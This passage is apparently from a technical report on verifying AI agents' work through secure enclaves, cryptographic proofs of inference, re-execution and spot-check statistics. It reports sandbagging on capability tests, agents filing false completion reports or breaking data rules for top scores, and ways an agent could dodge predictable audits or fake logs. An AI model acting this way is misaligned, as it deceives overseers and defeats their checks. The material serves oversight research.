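5. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the nonce. The contractor can't reuse an old report, because it would contain the wrong number.
6. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects.

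The client must not get the expected value from the contractor, or the check would be self-attested again. Trask and colleagues solve this with reproducible builds: anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same file, and so the same hash. The client can compile the scanner itself or rely on someone else who has. If the contractor substituted another program, one honest person who compiled the code could expose the substitution by publishing the mismatch.

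A matching measurement is of little use if someone can change the software after it is measured. If the enclave accepts remote logins, an administrator could log in after the processor signs the report and change the scanner, leaving the client with a genuine report about a program that has since changed. The software in an enclave therefore must have no remote login, keyboard or screen, and needs tight limits on outgoing messages.

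### Attaching the result

So far the client knows which program is running but not what it found. To attach the result, the processor can also sign a small piece of data that the program supplies. The scanner would hash the release, its own list of password patterns and its findings, and the processor would sign those hashes together with the measurement. The client can then check that the release it receives is the one the program scanned.

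*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses this method for AI agents. A guardrail is a program that screens an agent's inputs and outputs. An open-source wrapper containing the guardrail runs in the enclave and loads the developer's private agent as a secret input. Each reply comes with a signed report that covers the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and reply. Without seeing the agent, the user can confirm that the reply went through that guardrail. A client could ask for the password scanner to be the guardrail, so that code from the agent would reach the client only after a scan.

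### Safety tests inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety tests among parties that don't trust each other. The auditor can't see the developer's weights, and the developer can't see the auditor's questions and marking code, which it might otherwise train its model on. The company that owns the computer can't see the weights or the test. A regulator can see the test because it agrees on the questions and code with the auditor beforehand.

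The developer and the auditor each check the enclave's report, then encrypt their material so that only the enclave can read it. The enclave runs the test and produces a single overall score. It then publishes a signed record in a public log, linking that score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. The enclave had no access to a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models, so they ran the model on an ordinary processor and compressed its weights to save memory.

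The enclave processed 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and 202 on a GPU. The enclave therefore slowed the model by about 10%, and the lack of a GPU accounted for nearly all the rest of the slowdown. Processing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours and costs $5.80 in the enclave, compared with eight minutes and $0.12 on the GPU, so the enclave costs about 48 times as much. (The paper's headline ratio of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave.) The compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version.

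Schnabl and colleagues predicted that GPUs with enclave support would reduce the overhead to about five times. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a much lower overhead for NVIDIA's version, less than 7% when running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one.

Trask and colleagues have since used such a GPU to test a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The project involved Google, the Singapore AI safety institute and three non-profit groups. The test used private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and from the Singapore institute, whose questions covered harmful content in the local context. They reported a computing overhead below 5%. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, had used five sample questions and GPT-2, a model from 2019.

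In the pilot, Google wanted to hide parts of the program that runs its model, but code the evaluators couldn't read might copy their questions out of the enclave. The design by Trask and colleagues lets each side hide parts of its code as long as those parts call only functions on an approved list. The list contains basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data anywhere.

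### Trusting the chip maker

Hardware attestation moves trust from the machine's owner to the company that made the chip. If a chip's secret numbers leak, or the maker mishandles the keys behind its certificates, someone could sign a false report. The lowest layers of software are also closed-source, so nobody outside the company can rebuild them and compare hashes. But Trask and colleagues argue that every customer gets the same closed layers, which makes it hard for a cloud company to use them against a single customer.

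One argument for the enclave is that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to break it. That is reassuring when the cloud company is a neutral third party, but in the pilot Google owned both the model under test and the cloud that ran it. The evaluators therefore depended heavily on the chip makers and on how well the hardware resists attacks by people with access to the building. Researchers have published physical attacks that defeat the protections on some secure processors.

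Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes a false score harder to pass off but secrets easier to steal, because a failure in any one enclave would leak the weights and questions. Even this approach may not work against the strongest opponents. Ansari rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI models in use, and found none adequate when a capable state runs the model.

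### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. A developer could use one to prove a test score as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. The evaluator sends the test questions.
3. The developer runs the model and returns each answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
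4. The evaluator checks the proofs on an ordinary computer and marks the answers.

If the answers are sensitive too, the developer can extend the proof to cover the grading and reveal only the score. But the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them, so this arrangement protects only the model, while an enclave can also protect the test.

To build the proof, the developer writes the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers. There can be hundreds of billions of them, far too many for the evaluator to check. Let *e*₀, *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ be the errors in the equations, so that each is zero if its equation holds. They can serve as the coefficients of a polynomial:

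*E*(*z*) = *e*₀ + *e*₁*z* + *e*₂*z*² + … + *e*ₙ*z*ⁿ

*E*(*z*) is zero for every *z* if all the equations hold, but for at most *n* values of *z* if even one fails. The evaluator therefore waits until the developer has committed to its numbers, then picks *z* at random and asks for a proof that *E*(*z*) is zero. With 600 billion equations (about 2³⁹) and 2¹²⁴ possible values of *z*, the probability that a false calculation passes is at most about 2⁻⁸⁵.

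This is a simplified version. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses polynomials with many variables, which improve the odds of catching a false proof, and a series of smaller checks to establish the value at the random point. Solberg calculates that a false proof has about a 2⁻¹⁰³ chance of passing per attempt, or one in 10³¹, partly because the system requires a lot of computation for each attempt.

### What proofs cost in late 2026

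Proofs have become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which its researchers built with academic and industry partners and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds.

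The table compares it with Sable, using FlashProve figures from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | About 44 tokens a second |
| Computing time compared with running the model | 72–94 times | 41–50 times |
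| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor core or thread | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overheads have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so proving its output takes less computation than its total size suggests.

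A company that serves millions of replies is unlikely to accept a fortyfold increase in computing, but an evaluator might. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, and the proof takes 92.5 seconds. A test with 500 questions of that length would cost about $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU.

Sable suits only models whose weights are already public, because each proof reveals a little of the model. Someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct every weight. FlashProve avoids this, but by default each proof checks just one token, the model's top choice to follow a stretch of text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser rule. This description of FlashProve comes from Solberg, whose competing system checks every token, including the random choices models make when they write.

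Sampling might reduce the work of proving a calculation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a method that commits to a record of the whole calculation but proves only randomly chosen pieces of it. If half of the calculation is wrong, each sample has a 50% chance of missing the fault, and the chance that 105 samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The default settings take 105 samples from each of three groups and accept any calculation with less than half its work wrong, so a provider could skip 49% of the work on every reply. Lowering that threshold to 10% increases the total from 315 samples to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. In one test, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU, so the method is still slow.

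*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even lighter check that opens only the values along a sampled path through the network. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the developer needs a few milliseconds to commit to the calculation, and the client needs about 12 milliseconds to check the sample. But the proof includes some of the model's weights, so it also gives up some secrecy.

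### Proving the right thing

A cryptographic proof can be relied on without trusting the chip maker or the machine's owner, as long as the mathematics is sound and the equations describe the intended check. The equations are easier to get wrong than the mathematics.

Proof systems use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a false equation can look true. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 15 and 3 are the same. Sable's numbers wrap at about two billion, and Solberg had to show that no quantity in the model's calculation gets large enough for this to matter. A proof can also leave something out. According to Solberg, FlashProve's equations don't cover where a reply should stop, so a reply that the provider cut short still passes as valid.

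The client also has to know which model and settings the proof should cover. Besides the weights, Sable relies on many fixed numbers and tables. Solberg warns that the server must never supply the fingerprint for these numbers and tables, because it could then choose different tables and still produce valid proofs.

Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that FlashProve's protocol accepts only true statements. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. But the team also wrote a slow reference checker in Lean, and the fast checker agreed with it on every test proof.

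A more basic problem is that FlashProve and Sable both prove statements about a converted version of the model rather than the original. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary slightly with the chip and how many requests it handles at once. Proofs need exact results, so both systems first convert the model to whole-number arithmetic.

The converted model behaves a little differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two newer Qwen models, the conversion changed scores on knowledge and mathematics tests by less than two percentage points. A proof of a safety score would therefore apply exactly to the public product only if the company served the converted model. Song built FlashProve-Next to avoid the conversion by checking each sampled step of the ordinary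 calculation, with a margin for rounding.

### A named program on named inputs

Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs both establish that a particular program ran on particular inputs and gave a particular output. They would establish this even if the program were a bad check, such as a password scanner with an empty pattern list. An enclave could also certify a low score on a dangerous-capability test even if the model had deliberately underperformed, as GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes did on Apollo's knowledge tests.

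An overseer also needs to know which program the evidence covers. FlashProve can prove that a particular model wrote "scan complete, no findings", but the client wants to know whether the scanner ran. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) proved a complete run by a coding assistant in 99.7 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds, so proofs of longer agent work are becoming practical. Even so, an overseer needs separate evidence that a tool returned what the transcript shows. Song notes that FlashProve-Next does not cover whether tool results are true. For the scan, running the scanner itself in an enclave would be simpler, since it is an ordinary program and much smaller than a language model.

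Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, points out that an agent can acquire new tools while it runs, without any change to its own code. A measurement of the program doesn't show these new abilities, so a client would also need the signed record to include the list of permitted tools, and a rule that any change to that list cancels the approval.

### Is the tested model the one on sale?

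The evidence from an evaluation identifies the tested model, but the developer could still sell a different one. To narrow this gap, the developer has to use the same fingerprint for both the evaluation and the product.

The design by Schnabl and colleagues includes a check that the deployed model is the one that was audited. When the model goes into service, a new enclave fetches the signed audit result from the public log, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and stops if they differ from the audited ones. Each customer then receives a signed record that links the reply to the model and its audit score. A FlashProve commitment could serve the same purpose. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary published by the research group FAR.AI, describes proof of which model version is running as technically feasible with current methods. It adds that developers have their own reason to want such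 proof, because it would also reveal tampering by insiders.

An exact match is a strict requirement because even a small change to the model breaks it. Irregular and Apollo tested "near-final" versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, and a near-final model has a completely different hash from the final one. The hash can't show whether the difference matters, so the developer would have to repeat the tests on the final weights. Schnabl and colleagues offer an alternative for compressed models, in which an enclave compresses the original and certifies that the new model came from it. That certificate doesn't establish that the two models are equivalent, and the drop from 58.9% to 51.4% on their knowledge test suggests they aren't.

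A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by adding hidden instructions, called a system prompt, or by placing a different safety filter around it. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, and users can compare this list with the enclave's report. Song's commitment likewise covers hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each token.

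Hardware attestations and cryptographic proofs cover only the replies that carry them. A developer could serve the audited model to customers who ask for attestations and a cheaper model to everyone else. A regulator could prevent this by requiring an attestation with every reply, which is affordable with secure enclaves but not yet with full cryptographic proofs.

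## When does running the check again settle the matter?

A client that has received the contractor's code doesn't need secure hardware or a cryptographic proof to find out whether the code contains passwords. It can run the scanner itself. Re-execution means that someone other than the agent runs the required check again and compares the results. For the release, it takes five steps:

1. Fix the version. The client hashes the files it received and confirms that they are the release named in the agent's report.
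2. Fix the environment. The client uses the same scanner version, password patterns and settings, and the same versions of any software the tests depend on.
3. Fix the inputs. The client takes the list of required files and tests from its own records, not from the report.
4. Run the scan and the tests on a machine the agent can't reach.
5. Compare the findings and the number of files and tests with those in the report. Start times and durations will differ, which doesn't matter.

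If the scan finds a password, the client can open the file and check. If it finds nothing, the release passes now, but the client still doesn't know whether the agent ran the scan earlier, because clean code passes whether or not the agent scanned it. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on proving what a model computed, likewise notes that a valid proof of a replay is not evidence that an earlier run took place.

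An overseer deciding whether to publish usually needs to know only that the release passes. Whether the agent ran the scan matters more if the overseer paid for it or wants to know how far to trust the agent's future reports. A failed rerun doesn't prove the agent lied. The scanner's maker may have added a new pattern since the first scan, or a test may fail only at certain times of day.

### Ten announced fixes, checked again

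Lei and Lei re-checked their ten announced code fixes by searching the source code for each protective feature and the place where the program used it. They confirmed six in the file named in the announcement. Of the other four, two were in a different file, and one was in a file with the right name but in a folder outside the search. They had recorded the last one as a failure, but its code was in the named file. They could not reconstruct the rule behind that verdict and relabelled it "not reproducible".

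All ten features turned up somewhere, so the study doesn't support the suggestion in its abstract that some fixes might not exist. With only ten cases, the 95% interval for the share of unconfirmed fixes runs from 12% to 74%. Lei and Lei were also checking their own platform. They searched the code without running it, so a fix that was present but didn't work would have passed.

Another of their tests seems to have the order of events reversed. It failed three claims because the named file had not changed since the announcement, but an honest agent normally announces a fix after making it.

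A re-check also depends on good records. Lei and Lei kept a hash of every file they examined, but they did not keep the exact rule they had applied to reach the irreproducible verdict, so nobody could repeat that check.

### Rerun the check, not the agent

Running a scanner twice on the same files should give the same findings, but giving an agent the same job twice often produces different work. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, measured both kinds of variation. They had coding agents improve a program that predicts late flights, then scored each program on a million flights the agents had never seen, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When they re-ran a finished program, its score changed by no more than about 0.0002. When they ran the same agent again, the scores typically varied by 0.0107, about 50 times as much.

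An overseer should therefore repeat the check on the delivered work rather than ask the agent to redo the whole job. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one agent's work on 32 test cases five times. The agent passed 15 cases every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. If the agent passes one of those 16 and then fails it on a second attempt, the first pass may still have been genuine.

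A score can also be reproducible but not deserve acceptance. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that in 10 of 312 runs, the agent's program broke the task's rules about data, for instance by training on labelled examples reserved for evaluation. These runs included the seven highest scores. The researchers had computed every score themselves, so the scores were real. They found the violations only by tracing how each program used its data.

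### Why a model's test score changes

Many safety claims are scores from tests of AI models, and these scores can change even when the model stays the same.

One reason is sampling. A model normally chooses each token by a weighted random draw. Setting its "temperature" to 0 should remove this randomness, because the model then always takes the most likely token.

In practice, the answers still vary, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the arithmetic. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

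Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batching. A server processes many users' requests together, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further from there. After the company made the order of arithmetic independent of the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

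Small differences matter more when a model works as an agent, because each action affects the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on the same 500 programming tasks, making 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation.

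Scores can vary more between runs when a model marks the answers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one 95-task test 23 times without changing the setup, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. The judge in that test writes new marking criteria each time, so both the agent's work and the standard for judging it can change. If a developer published only the best run, the score would be real but 7.4 points above the average, and most reruns would score well below it.

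### A reported 92% and a rerun of 88%

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 92% of 500 dangerous requests, and an outside evaluator runs the test again and gets 88%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 500 + 0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.019,

or 1.9 percentage points. The gap of 4 points is about 2.1 standard errors. If nothing had changed between the runs, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 3.5% of the time. That is suggestive but not proof. An evaluator who re-ran 30 honest tests would expect to see about one such gap.

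This calculation treats the two runs as if they had used different questions. If both used the same 500, the evaluator can learn more by comparing the two answers to each question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose the model refused 30 requests only in the first run and 10 only in the second. The difference is still 4 points, but its standard error is now about 1.25 points, so the difference is 3.2 standard errors.

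That would be strong evidence that something had changed, though not necessarily the model. The developer might have used a different system prompt or safety filter. The evaluator needs the developer's individual answers for this comparison, so an overseer should ask for them along with the score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that also averaging several runs can reveal differences several times smaller.

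A rerun can also support the original result. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether workplace agents respect limits on their authority, had reused old logs for some of its scores. Repeating that part produced 330 pairs of runs, and the average score rose by only 0.30 points. The 95% interval ran from a fall of 2.4 points to a rise of 3.3, so a small bias could have gone unnoticed. No model's overall score changed by more than 1.33 points, but the top two models swapped places.

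### Checking text against the model that supposedly wrote it

A verifier with a copy of a model can check whether the model produced a given text without generating the text again. The verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through the copy together, which is faster than generating the answer because the model can process all the tokens at once. The verifier then needs a way to tell whether a mismatch comes from rounding differences or from a different model.

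*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's internal values. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, each token has 4,096 of them. Rounding affects the small values most, so the provider records only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens. Each record takes 258 bytes. The verifier recomputes these values and rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 differ substantially in size, or if the rest differ too much on average.

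Honest runs on different chips and software produced at most 28 such mismatches, while runs with a hidden change to the prompt produced at least 67. The method made no errors in tests that also covered substituted models and reduced numerical precision. However, Ong and colleagues set their limits after examining the same error statistics, so new data would be a fairer test. They also say the method may miss slight retraining or a change to 8-bit precision, and can't detect a provider that uses a cheaper model to write the text and the full model only to produce the record.

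A matching record shows that a text is consistent with a model's calculations, not that the model chose the words. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider could write any text itself, such as "scan complete, no findings", run it through the model and obtain a perfect record.

Their main method instead checks which tokens (words or parts of words) the model chose. The provider and verifier use the same random seed, a number that determines all the random draws, so the verifier can calculate which token the model should have chosen each time. More than 98% of tokens match in honest runs. For the others, the verifier measures how close the provider's token came to being chosen in the verifier's own calculation, then averages this over the text. A narrow miss is probably due to rounding, but many wide misses suggest that the provider used a different model or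 different settings.

With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model from a version compressed to 4 bits almost perfectly, scoring above 0.999 out of 1 with false alarms limited to 1%. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The method did less well when the verifier allowed for several kinds of hardware. For one model, it then failed to reliably detect a small increase in sampling temperature, but Karvonen and colleagues fixed this by giving more weight to rare, large deviations.

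A check that allows for rounding differences also leaves some room for undetected tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 compressed model files. A user could check such a file by rebuilding it from the original, but the result can depend on the compiler, chip type and arithmetic settings, and none of the files came with a record of these. A check loose enough to accept this honest variation could miss scattered changes to as much as 0.2% of the weights, and it failed to detect a targeted edit. One compiler setting made the rebuilt files identical in every case tested, with almost no loss of quality. Where an exact match is possible, keeping the build environment constant is better than loosening the comparison.

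Customers of closed models can't use these methods, because, as Song notes, they lack the weights, the full prompt and the seed. The methods are useful to people who rent open-weight models, developers checking their own servers, and evaluators with special access. The allowance also has to suit the model, since Zhou found that reproducibility varied by a factor of 5.8 across nine models from seven providers.

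### Two parties and a referee

Some computations, such as training a large model, are too expensive for an overseer to repeat. The overseer can instead pay two parties to run the same computation. If their results differ, a method called refereed delegation identifies a wrong one without repeating the whole run. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) credits the approach to Canetti and colleagues (2013).

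The two parties start from the same state and finish in different ones, so there must be a step where they start in agreement and end in disagreement. In a computation of a million steps, the referee can find it as follows:

1. Both parties commit to a hash of their state after each step, so that neither can change its account later.
2. The referee compares the two hashes at step 500,000.
3. If they match, the referee searches the second half. If they differ, it searches the first half.
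4. The referee keeps halving the range until one step remains.

Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, this takes about 20 rounds. The referee then runs the remaining step itself, starting from the state that both parties accept, and rejects any result that differs from its own. The overseer gets the right answer if at least one party is honest, whereas a majority vote requires most parties to be honest. But if both parties return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute, so the overseer accepts it.

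AI models complicate this procedure because their states can take up many gigabytes, and two honest parties may get different results on different chips. Arun and colleagues narrow the dispute first to one training step and then to one operation within it, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. They also wrote software that performs the arithmetic in the same order on every chip, which added about 60% to the computing time for a small Llama model. Two such runs use about 3.2 times as much computing time as one ordinary run. Cryptographic proofs still take far more computation, but they don't require an honest second party.

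*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets the parties use ordinary software and tolerates small differences between their results. One party runs the model and posts the result with a deposit. Anyone who repeats the run and gets a substantially different result can challenge the posted one before a deadline, and the dispute then narrows to one operation.

The referee can compare that operation with the largest rounding error mathematically possible, but this limit is loose enough that up to 2.4% of the researchers' own attacks on one language model succeeded. A tighter limit, based on measured differences between chips, stopped all their attacks and rejected no honest results, but applying it requires a committee with an honest majority. The system also depends on someone having a reason to repeat the work, because a result that nobody challenges becomes final.

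If the client's scan finds a password that the contractor's scan missed, the client can point to the line, and no third party has to decide who is right.

### Where re-execution fails

Some actions can't be repeated safely. If an agent has refunded a customer, repeating the task would send a second refund. An overseer can inspect the payment record or rerun the task on a copy of the system, but neither shows whether the customer had agreed to the refund beforehand.

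The environment may also have changed. A website the agent consulted may have new content, or an update to another program may have broken a test that used to pass. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, dealt with this by replaying agents' recorded commands in a fresh copy of the original environment and saving the final state. Other agents then worked out what the task required and tested the saved state against it.

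They used this method to choose among five attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. Of the 36 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the method ranked a successful attempt first, or joint first, in 30, compared with 24 when the same model judged only the transcripts. In two of the six failures, the verifier could not run the decisive check, for example because it needed an image-analysis model that wouldn't run in the test environment. In another two, the verifier approved failed work because it took the expected answer from the state the agent left behind, so those checks were still self-attested even though the agent hadn't run them.

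Running a check again repeats any mistakes in the check itself. One of the tasks asked for a fast program to solve a standard problem about square matrices (grids of numbers). The benchmark's correctness tests always used the same random seed, so they tried only one matrix of each size. A program with a rounding fault passed and would have passed every rerun. The verifier built by Sun and colleagues tried 4,083 inputs of its own and found one that produced a wrong answer. Similarly, a company that has run its password scan twice would probably learn more from a different scanner than from a third run, unless both scanners use the same list of patterns.

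The remaining limit is the time and number of runs a check can require. When Sun and colleagues had their verifier check an agent's claims during the work, tasks took about ten times as long. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that reliably telling their agents apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. A company can repeat a quick password scan for every release, but it will have to choose which of the more demanding checks to run again.

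## How many reports must be spot-checked?

A company that can't repeat every demanding check can still repeat some of them. In a spot check, the overseer picks reports at random and verifies each one fully, usually by running the check again. The number of reports to verify depends on the goal. Finding out whether an agent files false reports requires verifying a roughly fixed number, however many reports there are. Ensuring that the agent doesn't gain from false reports requires verifying a fixed share of all reports, which may be far more or far fewer, depending on the total.

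### The chance of catching a false report

Let *p* be the share of reports that are false, and *s* the chance that an audit recognises a false report when it examines one. A single random audit exposes a false report with probability *ps* and finds nothing with probability 1 − *ps*. If the audits are independent, *n* of them all find nothing with probability (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false report is therefore

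1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ.

If 2% of reports are false and audits always detect a false report, each audit has a 98% chance of finding nothing. Since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05, 149 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one false report. The table shows how many audits are needed for the same 95% chance in other cases.

| Share of reports that are false | Audits needed if they recognise every false report | Audits needed if they recognise 80% |
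|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 598 | 748 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 53% | 4 | 6 |

The 53% in the last row is the lower limit for the rate of false claims of a complete review in OverclaimBench. A company that gives an agent long, tedious jobs could discover a problem that bad with a handful of audits, but rare false reports take many more audits to find.

The value of *s* depends on how the auditor works. For example, checking claim by claim raised GPT-6 Astra's detection rate from 60% to 87%. If those rates held for whole reports, a company where 2% of reports are false would need 249 audits at the 60% rate and 171 at the 87% rate. Someone would also have to confirm each catch, because the formula counts only false reports that are correctly caught, and a model sometimes flags honest claims.

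The value of *s* also depends on which claim the auditor is testing. If the code contains no passwords, rerunning a password scan can't show whether the agent ran the original scan, so *s* is zero for that claim unless the auditor also reads the harness's log.

Finding one false report isn't enough to estimate how common they are. If 149 audits find three false reports, the best estimate of the rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.8%.

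### Samples from a fixed batch

The formula treats the supply of reports as endless. For a batch of known size, nuclear safeguards inspectors, who check that nobody has diverted material to weapons, use an approximation that suits spot checks too. Let *N* be the number of reports, *d* the number that are false, and β the chance of missing all of them that the overseer will accept. Each false report stays out of a sample of *n* with probability 1 − *n*/*N*. Treating the false reports as independent, all *d* stay out with probability (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵈ. Setting this equal to β and solving for *n* gives

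*n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*d*)).

With 500 reports, ten of them false, and β = 0.05, the required number of audits is 129.4, rounded up to 130 (an exact count gives 129). This is lower than 149, the figure for the other case with 2% false reports, because an auditor working through a batch never draws the same report twice. If auditors recognise only 80% of the false reports they check, dividing by 0.8 raises the number to about 162.

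A sample of 130 would contain 2.6 of the ten false reports on average. If a company corrected only the ones it found, about seven would remain, so finding even one false report is a reason to check more of the batch.

If *n* audits find no false reports, the share of false reports is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The upper limit is therefore about 10% after 30 clean audits and 1% after 300. If the audits detect only 80% of false reports, the limit after 300 is 1.25%.

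The rule holds only for reports like the ones in the sample. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired gates had no recorded failures until the researchers introduced new kinds of faults into the work.

Sampling is a poor defence when a single skipped check would be disastrous. If one report among *N* is false, *n* audits include it with probability *n*/*N*. With 500 reports, the 130 audits that work well against ten false reports have only a 26% chance of finding a single one, and a 95% chance would take 475 audits. A company in that position should put a gate on every release and use spot checks only for failures it can survive.

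### Auditing the riskiest reports

False reports probably cluster in certain kinds of work. Suppose a batch of 500 reports contains ten false ones, eight of which concern the 50 longest jobs. Auditing 20 reports chosen at random from the whole batch gives a 34% chance of catching a false one, compared with 99% if the 20 are chosen at random from the 50 longest jobs.

Advani's word-frequency classifier offers a similar gain with AI agents. Reviewing the 10% of runs it ranked most suspicious would catch about seven times as many false successes as reviewing a random 10%.

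Spot-checking fails if the agent can predict which reports will be checked. If an agent learns that only long jobs are audited, it can skip safety checks on short ones without risk of being caught. A classifier that selects reports by their wording may be even easier to evade, because an agent can change how it writes without changing what it does. If a developer trains an agent on the results of such audits, training will favour whatever the audits fail to catch, even if the agent isn't scheming.

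Every report should therefore have some chance of an audit, with extra audits where the risk is higher. In the example, moving five of the 20 audits to the 450 shorter jobs only lowers the chance of a catch among the long jobs from 99% to 96%. But each short job then has about a 1% chance of an audit, which may be too low to deter anyone.

### Why the record comes before the draw

If an agent learns which reports the company will check, it can repair those and leave the others alone. It might run the missing scan late, or write a plausible log for a scan that never happened. The company should therefore collect all 500 reports and their supporting records before it draws the sample.

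If the records are too large or too confidential to hand over, the agent can give the company a hash of each one instead. The agent then supplies the full record for each report in the sample, and the company checks that the record matches the hash it already has.

The sample must also be unpredictable. If a company audits every tenth report, or picks reports using a random seed that the agent can read, the agent can work out before it starts which reports will be checked. A contractor might also worry that a client is choosing reports unfairly. The two could agree to base the sample on a public random number released after the deadline for handing over records.

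An agent that commits to its records in advance can still invent all 500, but it has to do so before it knows which ones an auditor will test.

### When skipping a check doesn't pay

So far we have assumed that the share of false reports is fixed. But an agent that responds to incentives may change its behaviour when the audits change, a situation game theorists have studied since the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms control, where a state might hide weapons from inspectors who could visit only a few sites. Researchers later applied the same methods to accounting, insurance and pollution.

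In the simplest version, skipping a check brings the agent some gain, such as saved time. If an audit exposes the false report, the agent pays a penalty. Skipping doesn't pay when

audit rate × *s* × penalty > gain.

With a gain of 1, a penalty of 20 and *s* = 0.8, the audit rate must exceed 1 ÷ (0.8 × 20), or 6.25%. This assumes that the agent keeps its gain even when caught. If it loses the gain as well, about 6% is enough. With a penalty of 5, the rate must exceed 25%. With a penalty below 1.25, the agent still benefits on average from skipping the check, even if the company audits every report.

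Deterrence depends on the audit rate, not the number of audits. A rate above 6.25% requires at least 32 audits for 500 reports, far fewer than the 130 needed to be fairly sure of finding at least one of ten false reports. For 10,000 reports, it requires at least 626. If 2% of those 10,000 were false, a company that ran only 149 audits would probably find at least one false report, but each false report would carry an expected penalty of only 0.24, against a gain of 1. The 450 short jobs in the earlier example would need 29 audits, not five.

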